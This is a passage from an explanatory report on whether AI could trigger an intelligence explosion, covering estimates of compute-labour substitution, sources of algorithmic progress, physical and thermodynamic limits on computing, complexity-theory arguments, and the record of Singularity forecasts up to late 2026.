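| near 0 | no increase | no increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | about 35 times | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of staff, their wages, the price of computing and the amount used for research, giving 27 observations. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If computing power is a good substitute for researchers, the companies should have responded by using far more of it per employee.

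In Whitfill and Wu's first model, which counts raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour (σ) is 2.58. Each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with about 2.6 per cent more computing per employee, so the two inputs look like strong substitutes.

The second model counts the near-frontier experiments that a company can run, meaning tests close in size to its best AI models. These experiments became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper, because the best models grew so fast. With this change, σ is estimated at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

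If σ is above 1, a fixed number of chips does not prevent a software-only explosion, and whether one happens depends on whether *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion could happen only if each proportional improvement in algorithms made the next one easier to find. A constant human staff would then be enough to cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Even with σ below 1, progress would continue because companies keep buying chips, but automating the researchers would do little to speed it up.

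Even a σ of exactly 1 might not be enough. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort. A 1 per cent increase in labour then adds only a third of a per cent to effort, so the effective returns fall about threefold. All their central estimates for *r*, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, would then fall below the threshold of 1.

Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates deserves much confidence. They had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in the same year imply about nine times as much for research as for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio would distort both results. The assumption especially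 weakens the second model, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. Whitfill and Wu accept that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

The first model has problems too. Its estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when computing prices were calculated differently. Allowing for the size of the best models reversed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right thing to count.

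The paper is more useful for showing that the dispute is over whether experiments have to grow along with the best models. Chan and colleagues conclude from the paper that a software-driven explosion is probably impossible if experiments do have to grow, but that nobody yet knows whether they do.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had reduced the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference, and all the tested changes since 2012 together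 reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that help larger models more. The main one is the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher level that took more computing to reach. At the amounts of computing in use by 2023, the extrapolated advantage is about 350 times. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data adds a further factor of 3.7. The two changes account for about ten of the nearly twelve doublings in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

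The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer trained in the study had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), thousands of times fewer than the large models of 2023. The study's total of about 3,400 times is also 6.5 times smaller than the original estimate. Better data or untested improvements may explain the gap.

If the pattern is right, part of this progress would end if computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

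capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* the computing power used for training. Once *A* has caught up with *T*, even brilliant new algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips.

But a fixed amount of computing power can still be large. A leading company already has enough chips to benefit from ideas that work best at large scale, so a new design as good as the transformer would help it immediately. Finding that design may be harder. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an idea may look unimpressive in small tests, or even make a small model worse, and millions of AI researchers with seven minutes of chip time each would probably discard it.

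### Cheaper experiments

The transformer also shows that researchers can demonstrate a very important idea with little computing power. In 2017, its inventors trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight chips, and it beat the best existing translation systems.

There are other such cases. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing went into developing each one. Half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips, or to the amount of computing used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone would probably not slow progress in algorithms dramatically. However, the count gives every improvement equal weight, and Gundlach and colleagues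 found that a few provide most of the gain. Among the improvements that needed more computing, the amount required also doubled every year, as one would expect if experiments do have to grow with the best models.

Researchers can make small experiments more informative by training a series of models of increasing size and extending the trend to full size. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this fixed advantage doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the number of tests still cannot grow with the number of researchers. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller tests were enough.

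Extrapolation can also go wrong. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI used small models to work out how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. Their rule worked well in the range they had tested but became increasingly wasteful as models grew. Researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022, and this is the change to which Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency.

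Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they don't necessarily increase the number of near-frontier experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient and the company uses the gain to build a better model, a test close to the new model's size takes as much computing power as before. The company could instead keep its best model at the same level for a while and train it with half the computing power, which would let it run twice as many tests. It would then wait longer for a better model, and so for better AI researchers.

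DeepSeek-V3 is an example of progress with few chips. Its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, had limited access to the best chips because of export controls. Epoch AI reports that the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 2,000 chips running for two months. But that figure excludes earlier experiments, and a company behind the leaders can save a lot of computing power by copying what has already worked elsewhere.

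In its report on automated research, Forethought expected limited computing power to slow progress but thought workarounds might still allow an explosion. The evidence for these workarounds makes an early burst of progress plausible with today's chips, but it is much weaker for a long series of doublings, because experiments that need little computing power would run out first.

### The length of a training run

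A full training run can take three months or more, and each of its many steps starts from the result of the one before. If every new generation has to be trained from scratch, even AI researchers that do a year's thinking in a day must wait for the run to finish before they get a more capable successor. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant delay of this kind, but found no direct evidence of how much these runs would slow an automated laboratory.

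A company could avoid some of the waiting by improving a model it already has, for instance with more reinforcement learning or better tools. It could also use more efficient algorithms to shorten its training runs. Suppose a run takes twelve weeks and algorithms then become four times as efficient. The company could train an equally good model in three weeks, a model with twice as much effective training in six, or a much better one in twelve. If it halved the length of its runs after every fourfold gain, they would take twelve weeks, then six, three and one and a half. New models would arrive sooner, but each would improve less on the last than if the company had kept to twelve-week runs.

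Ord notes that the generation time varies enormously with the kind of improvement. Inventing a new way to print chips may take decades, improving pretraining takes months, and rewriting the software that gives a model its tools and instructions can take seconds. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same, and he thinks it very unlikely that the whole process could ever take almost no time.

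### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Most economic models treat improvement as continuous, so that each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. Ord's paper, published in August 2026, treats improvement as a series of separate cycles. It proves that growth can then reach infinity in a finite time only if ability increases without limit over the cycles and infinitely many cycles fit into that time.

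The second condition requires cycles to shorten towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. Cycles that halve in length each time, as in Solomonoff's model, shorten fast enough. If the cycles instead take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (a half, a third and a quarter of the first), they still shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length grows without limit. If cycles cannot be shorter than some minimum length, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain from each cycle.

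For example, suppose each generation takes three months and brings a larger gain than the one before: 10 per cent, then 20, then 30, and so on. The table compares this with an ordinary exponential that grows equally fast in the first year. Ability starts at 1.

| Time | Generations | Ability with rising gains | Ability with steady exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 8 | 18 | 5.8 |
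| 3 years | 12 | 310 | 14 |
| 4 years | 16 | 11,000 | 33 |
| 5 years | 20 | 730,000 | 80 |

With rising gains, ability grows 2.4-fold in the first year and about 66-fold in the fifth. The yearly multiple keeps rising, so this growth eventually overtakes every exponential. But ability is still finite after five years, because only twenty generations have passed and the product of twenty finite numbers is finite. The same is true after fifty or five hundred years. Even the growth formula with *p* = 2 gives only 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over the first four cycles if the gain arrives once per cycle, although it reaches infinity at time 1 when improvement is continuous.

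Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. But a three-month cycle would be a serious problem for the fastest takeoff forecasts. A takeoff within days would have to happen between two full training runs, using only improvements to an existing model. A takeoff within a year would allow four generations, so a thousandfold gain would require each to be about 5.6 times as good as the last.

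Ord thinks an explosion might well go through several phases. As AI takes over the research, the generation time would fall from human timescales towards machine timescales, and the growth rate would rise. Once the generation time reached its minimum, the growth rate would stop rising, leaving steady exponential growth that is much faster than today's. Growth would finally level off as ability approached some ceiling.

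### Experiments that would settle the compute question

AI companies could measure σ directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives its research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they propose using AI labour instead.

AI labour would also make the experiment more informative, because a company could increase the amount of labour a hundredfold. If the two inputs matter equally, doubling the labour has no effect on research effort when σ is near 0, but raises it by 41 per cent when σ is 1 and by 47 per cent when σ is 2.58. Research is too unpredictable for anyone to distinguish 41 per cent from 47. With a hundred times the labour, research effort would increase 10-fold when σ is 1 and 35-fold when σ is 2.58.

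A second experiment could show whether tests have to grow with the best models. A company could take the improvements it has adopted over several years, along with some it rejected, and try each on models of many sizes to find the smallest test that would have identified the good ones. If that size has stayed about the same while the best models grew, small experiments are probably enough and automated researchers would not have to wait long for chips. If it has grown in proportion, Whitfill and Wu's second model is closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill also call for scaling studies, randomised computing budgets, and experiments that separate the effects of better data and better algorithms.

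METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year, but the company was still adding chips. Its recent progress cannot replace these experiments, because the dispute is about what happens when AI labour grows much faster than the supply of chips. Ord suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Those figures would show whether the cycle is still getting shorter or has reached a minimum.

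## The physical limits of computing

Computers will still use energy, give off heat and need time to pass signals around, however clever automated researchers become. The laws of physics limit all computers, but those limits are far above present technology. Silicon chips will probably stop improving long before they reach them, and the time it takes to build factories and power stations already restricts how fast companies can expand. These nearer limits matter more to a takeoff, because a limit a million times above today's level would leave room for enormous change.

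### The least energy a computer can use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. A memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one, so the cell becomes more orderly, and the second law of thermodynamics requires its surroundings to become more disorderly by at least as much. They do this by absorbing heat. The minimum for each erased bit is

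*E* = *k* × *T* × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, express the same limit as about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

To compare an AI chip with this limit, we have to assume how many bits it must erase in each operation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, assumes 8-bit numbers. Each operation, such as a multiplication, turns two of these numbers into one, so it loses about 8 bits. Rounding up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps gives a ceiling of roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. The note puts current chips at about 10¹³, some three million times lower. Nvidia's B200, a widely used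 AI chip, performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second on 1,000 watts, nearly seven million times below the ceiling.

The size of the gap depends on whether one measures a single gate switching or a whole token being produced. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that a modern logic gate uses a thousand to a million times Landauer's minimum each time it switches, but that producing a token uses 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the minimum. The minimum for a token covers erasing about sixty bits at most, which is enough to record the token but not to compute it. A model performs about a trillion operations per token, and each involves many erasures. Better hardware therefore can't close most of the larger gap. Models would also need far fewer operations, and nobody knows how few would be enough.

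Real machines will also stay some way above Landauer's minimum. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computer could reach it only by staying in equilibrium throughout, which would take forever, and that faster computation uses more energy. But Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A *reversible* computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it could use far less energy. It would still need blank memory for new results, and Takahashi and Hayashi point out that preparing this memory takes energy too, which is easy to overlook.

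### Mass and distance

Physics also limits speed. In 1962 Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's *E* = *mc*² with quantum mechanics and calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In 2000 Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, reached a similar figure for a hypothetical one-kilogram laptop. A system with energy *E* can pass through at most 2*E*/(πħ) distinct states a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so a kilogram of matter turned entirely into energy could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The laptop would run at about a billion degrees. These limits rule out infinite speed, but they don't help predict what engineers could build.

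The speed of light is a more practical limit. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second and take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. In that time a signal in a fibre covers 300 kilometres, so a machine the size of a small country could pass messages from end to end as quickly as a brain does. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would have only 1.5 nanoseconds, so it would have to fit into about 30 centimetres to be as well connected. Very fast minds would therefore have to be small or be split into many separate minds that wait for each other's messages. A million AI researchers working in parallel could tolerate such delays easily, as human scientists on different continents do.

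### How much better silicon can get

Nearly all AI chips use CMOS, the standard way of making digital circuits from silicon transistors. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum number of operations such a chip could perform per joule. They calculated the energy lost in the wires between transistors, and separately added up the main uses of energy in a chip designed only for efficiency. Their combined estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. They aimed to be right to within a factor of ten, so the possible improvement might be anywhere from 20-fold to 2,000-fold.

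A 200-fold gain takes between seven and eight doublings, or about fifteen years if efficiency doubles every two years. Automated chip design might shorten this, but factories would still need time to make and test each design.

*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) covers possible successors to ordinary silicon, including analogue circuits and circuits modelled on nerve cells. It sets a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Ho and colleagues' estimated limit for ordinary silicon works out at about 0.2 femtojoules, which is lower than the target for its replacements. The two papers may define an operation differently, since a 4-bit calculation is a very small one. But the difference may also mean that some hardware researchers expect ordinary silicon to stall well before its theoretical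 limit. A critic who expects chips to improve only tenfold from here has a reasonable case.

### Power stations and chip factories

More chips can make up for slow improvement in each chip, but somebody has to make and power them. International Energy Agency data cited in Nachtrieb and Smith's *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) appear to show that data centres used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and that their use had grown by about 15 per cent a year over five years. Nachtrieb and Smith describe this as AI's consumption, but Forethought's note attributes only 10 to 20 per cent of data-centre electricity to AI, which puts AI's share at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world total. That share has probably risen a good deal since.

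Forethought thinks AI's electricity consumption could perhaps grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 per cent of the world's present electricity. This would take about thirty years if consumption grew by 15 per cent a year, and less than seven if it doubled every year.

A company can build a data centre quickly if the chips already exist. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis in about four months, and brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. Chip plants take much longer. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and did not start large-scale production there until late 2024. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips also require, and it sold fewer than fifty in 2024.

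These delays limit how much can happen within a year, but they don't set a final ceiling, since a company could keep building for decades. Even if the world's stock of AI chips doubled annually, it would take ten years to grow a thousandfold. A thousandfold jump in AI within a year would therefore have to come almost entirely from software, and it would depend on how many experiments the existing chips could run.

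### The brain as a proof of possibility

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single modern AI chip can draw more than 1,000. Physics therefore allows human-level intelligence to run on about 20 watts, in ordinary matter at body temperature. Data centres used roughly 50 gigawatts on average in 2024. If machines could match the brain's efficiency, that much power would support about 2.5 billion human-level minds.

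The brain may not be far ahead of chips in arithmetic. Forethought's note estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. Over thirty years, this is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 5 × 10¹³ per joule, which is only about five times better than the note's figure for current chips. By this estimate, a B200 already does more operations per second than a brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, but if this one is roughly right, much of the brain's advantage comes from how it uses its operations, which in a machine would depend on software.

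The comparison does not show that engineers can find an equally good design, or when they might. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, and having a working example does not mean engineers know how to build one. The brain also doesn't show how far intelligence could exceed the human level. Forethought argues that there is plenty of room, because people spend only a small part of their lives on concentrated study, have to share ideas through language, and have brains that had to fit through a birth canal and run on what their owners could eat. These are good reasons to doubt that human intelligence is the maximum possible, but they don't establish how hard it would be to go further.

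The brain is also poor evidence for a runaway. Billions of human-level minds have existed, and for most of history their technology improved very slowly, so abundant human-level intelligence is not enough on its own to cause one. This history does not rule out a runaway in AI, because AI systems might be able to copy themselves and edit their own designs, which those minds could not do.

### Heat and the planet

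Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. People now use about 633 exajoules (633 × 10¹⁸ joules) a year. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun, so the direct heat from human energy use is a tiny part of the total. Present global warming comes mainly from greenhouse gases that trap the Sun's heat, not from this direct heat.

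A body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so it is possible to calculate how much extra heat would produce a given warming. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when the surface would reach 100 °C, which they call the Kelvin limit. It would take roughly 22,000 times present energy use. They also work out when energy use would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and then the entire output of the Sun:

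| Yearly growth in energy use | All sunlight reaching the Earth | Surface at 100 °C | Whole output of the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 910 years | 1,000 years | about 3,060 years |
| 3 per cent | about 300 years | about 330 years | about 1,020 years |
| 15 per cent | 61 years | 67 years | about 200 years |

The table is a strong argument against endless exponential growth. At 15 per cent a year, access to the Sun's entire output, instead of only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would extend growth by less than 150 years. But the bottom row exaggerates how near the limits are, because it applies the growth rate of data centres to all human energy use. If data centres alone grew at 15 per cent a year from their 2024 consumption, they would take about 107 years to heat the surface to 100 °C, rather than 67.

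Growth in energy use would have to stop long before the boiling point. In the same simple model, waste heat would warm the planet by 3 °C at 250 to 300 times present energy use, a level that growth of 3 per cent a year would reach in nearly two centuries. Climate feedbacks such as extra water vapour would bring that point closer. Robots might make possible an "industrial explosion" with yearly doublings. If energy use kept pace, it would grow 300-fold in little more than eight years. Waste heat could therefore restrict the later stages of an industrial explosion, but it is no obstacle to a software one.

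Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, note that fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat to the Earth, whereas solar and wind power only redirect heat that the Sun has already delivered. Dark solar panels on pale desert would still add some heat, because they would absorb more sunlight than the sand. Computing in orbit would keep the heat away from the Earth, but a data centre there could lose heat only by radiation. A one-gigawatt centre would need about a square kilometre of radiators at room temperature. Nachtrieb and Smith regard space as the obvious next step, a view that Smith's job at the rocket company Blue Origin may partly explain.

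### Problems that get harder as they grow

Some critics point to a mathematical limit rather than a physical one. Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For some problems, the number of steps roughly doubles with each extra item, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items in the same time. If intelligence depends on solving problems like these, even a vast increase in computing power might increase intelligence very little.

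Naam made this argument in his 2014 essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, long before his recent work on the strength of the improvement loop. His main example was chemistry. Computing power per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s, but the exact equations for a molecule were still impractical to solve for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximations took four times as long for a molecule twice as big. Naam supposed that designing a mind follows the same rule, with a mind twice as intelligent being four times as hard to design.

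Suppose the difficulty of building a mind is the square of its intelligence, and a human team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2, a task of difficulty 4. The AI has twice the team's ability, so in the same time it can manage a task of difficulty 8, which is enough to build a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. That is a gain of 41 per cent, and the next two gains are 19 and 9 per cent. In general, a mind of intelligence *I* builds one of intelligence 2√*I*, and the sequence 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, ... never passes 4. Naam concludes that the AI would at most double its intelligence.

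The calculation is correct, but the ceiling depends on every generation having the same time and resources. If each had ten times as much effort to spend, the ceiling would be 40 instead of 4, and if effort kept growing there would be no ceiling. The model leaves out the step that drives most recent forecasts, in which better AI can run more copies of itself. Naam might reply with his other example, Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores worked on designing better processors, yet the time for each doubling stayed about the same. Intel's experience suggests that a feedback loop need not accelerate, but its human workforce could not double whenever chip performance did.

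The essayist Gwern disputes almost every step of the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Complexity theorists usually prove results about exact answers in the worst case, while people and companies need good answers in ordinary cases. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. The best general method for an exact answer takes about 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities, which is impractical for even a hundred. But by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Similarly, in chemistry, AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins without solving the exact equations.

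Another option is to change the problem, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows markings on the floor. A small advantage can also have large effects when it is repeated. Gwern calculates that the chess program Komodo, at its 2016 strength, would beat Magnus Carlsen at his best in about 94 per cent of games and about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches, even though both players face the same explosion of possible moves.

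Gwern's reply refutes the claim that complexity keeps machines close to human ability. It is less effective against Naam's narrower point that each step in designing better minds might be harder than the last. No theorem establishes how hard these steps are, so we have to measure the returns to research, and the measurements so far are too rough to settle the question.

### The refutation of October 2026

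The most famous open question in complexity theory is whether P equals NP. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check that quickly. Most experts think P and NP differ, which would mean that no fast general method exists for solving some problems whose solutions are quick to check.

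Many researchers had assumed something stronger. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation, with a computer-checked proof. As Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explain, the new algorithm replaces *cn* with an exponent that grows in proportion to

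*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, but very slowly. If we ignore the formula's constant factor and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent for a million variables is still about 97 per cent of *n*. For as many variables as there are atoms in the observable universe, it is about half of *n*. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) expect that the method will never beat the programs engineers already use for such problems. The method also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

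The refutation therefore gives AI no new practical power, but it weakens any argument for a limit on AI that relies on unproved assumptions about hardness, since a widely used one turned out to be false. Gwern had listed this possibility among the weaknesses of Naam's argument. Mathematicians have not found that hard problems are easy in general, however. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P differs from NP. The result means, for example, that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a function of a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *VP ≠ VNP*). The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have seen VP versus VNP as a "warmup" for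 P versus NP since the late 1970s. P versus NP itself is still open.

If P differs from NP, the resulting limits apply to people as much as to machines, so they would not keep machines at our level. A fast method for solving NP problems would make it easy to find proofs of reasonable length, but AI has already found some such proofs without one.

### A ceiling far overhead

Forethought's note estimates how far AI could advance before reaching physical limits. It measures this in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it.

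| Source of growth | Estimated room |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 10¹² times |
| Better chips | about 200 times with present technology, about 10⁶ times near Landauer's limit |
| More chips and power | about 10⁵ times on Earth, about 10¹⁴ times with all the Sun's energy |

The software figure is the least certain. It assumes that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ operations, or 100,000 times as many as a human lifetime of learning. It then multiplies that 100,000 by a further 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for improvements on the brain. If GPT-6 took less computing than assumed, the first factor would be smaller. The figure for growth on Earth assumes about 3,000 times present energy use, which would require capturing roughly a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. That is physically possible, but people who wanted to keep their farms and forests would presumably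 oppose it. Even if each estimate were too high by a factor of a thousand, software alone could still improve a billionfold.

Physics rules out literally infinite AI capability. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) argues that limits on power, memory and bandwidth cap the rate of improvement and can guarantee that capability never becomes infinite in a finite time. It also proposes using such limits deliberately, with operators restricting a data centre's power if its AI begins to improve too fast.

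Computing can still grow a great deal under a cap on power. With present chips at full speed, and ignoring cooling, one gigawatt provides about 10²² operations a second. On Forethought's figures, that is a human lifetime of learning every 100 seconds. Near Landauer's limit, the same gigawatt would provide tens of thousands of lifetimes of learning every second. An AI that became a thousand times more efficient within a year and then stopped improving would break no physical law and need no new power stations. If no such jump happens, the more likely reasons are that good ideas became too hard to find, experiments took too long or machines still needed human judgement.

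## How Singularity forecasts have fared and where forecasters now disagree

Physics allows a Singularity, but nobody has measured the returns to research well enough to say whether automation would cause one. Many people therefore judge the forecast by the record of those who make it. A record is useful only if the forecasts specify an event, a deadline and a probability, so that people can check them later. Forecasters should also do better than a simple rule, such as assuming that the present trend will continue. Most older Singularity forecasts fall short of this standard because they give a date but no probability.

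### Predictions with dates

The first predicted dates were far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Vinge did a little better, because although no machine could outdo people in every area when his thirty years ended in 2023, his wider range runs to 2030. AI now surpasses nearly everyone at mathematics, though it can't yet run a research programme alone.

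Kurzweil has hardly moved his dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted the Singularity for 2045, according to Barbour's *Taming the machine*. He still expects it around then, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. This consistency may mean that his method was sound, or that he pays little attention to new evidence. His prediction of human-level AI by 2029 will be the first real test of his forecasts.

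The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book on the blog Crooked Timber, in *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005). He dismissed most of what Kurzweil said about biotechnology and nanotechnology, and pointed out that his copy had taken six weeks to arrive from America, as it would have in his great-grandfather's day. He took only the argument from Moore's law seriously. It implied that computing would get about a thousand times cheaper in twenty years, and he thought the economic effect would depend on the elasticity of demand for it. If people buy 2.5 times as much computing each time its price halves, they spend 25 per cent more on it, its share of the economy grows, and more and more of the economy grows at the speed of computing. If they buy only 1.6 times as much, they spend 20 per cent less, its share shrinks, and computing eventually becomes almost free while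 everything else carries on as before. Growth stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge.

He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but would not rule out unprecedented growth. His review has held up well. Nanorobots do not circulate in people's blood, computing kept getting much cheaper, and information technology's share of American business income has stayed small.

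In October 2026 he republished the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The joke is that fusion always remains the same number of years away. Recent forecasts of human-level AI, whether or not they prove right, have drawn nearer much faster than time has passed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the forecasting site Metaculus was fifty years away in 2020. By February 2026 it was 2033, seven years away, even after slipping by two years over the previous twelve months.

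Quiggin is less dismissive than his subtitle. When he reposted the review in late November as *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he described two possible outcomes. In one, superintelligent agents arrive and AI takes over the economy. In the other, AI transforms a few fields such as coding and mathematics, and investors lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He found the second a bit more plausible but added that "no one can tell for sure".

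Besides his argument from complexity, Naam predicted in his 2014 essay that there would be little progress towards general AI because companies had no commercial reason to build it. That prediction failed outright, and companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars trying. His other prediction, that even a human-level AI would not improve itself explosively, remains untested.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

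The most closely watched recent forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a leading AI company automates all its coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year (the *mode*), but their medians were somewhat later because they spread most of the probability over the many years after it.

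The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the quantities it had forecast were moving at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For instance, it had expected AI to score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

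Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have revised their forecasts several times since. The table gives their median forecasts unless otherwise noted. Most are for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep over its human engineers if it had to choose.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Takeoff during 2027 (mode) |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
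| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher "likely" during 2027 (all the authors) |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. The November change, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), was mostly a reaction to METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. They define a superhuman AI researcher as one that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI, which is close to Cotra's parity. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development.

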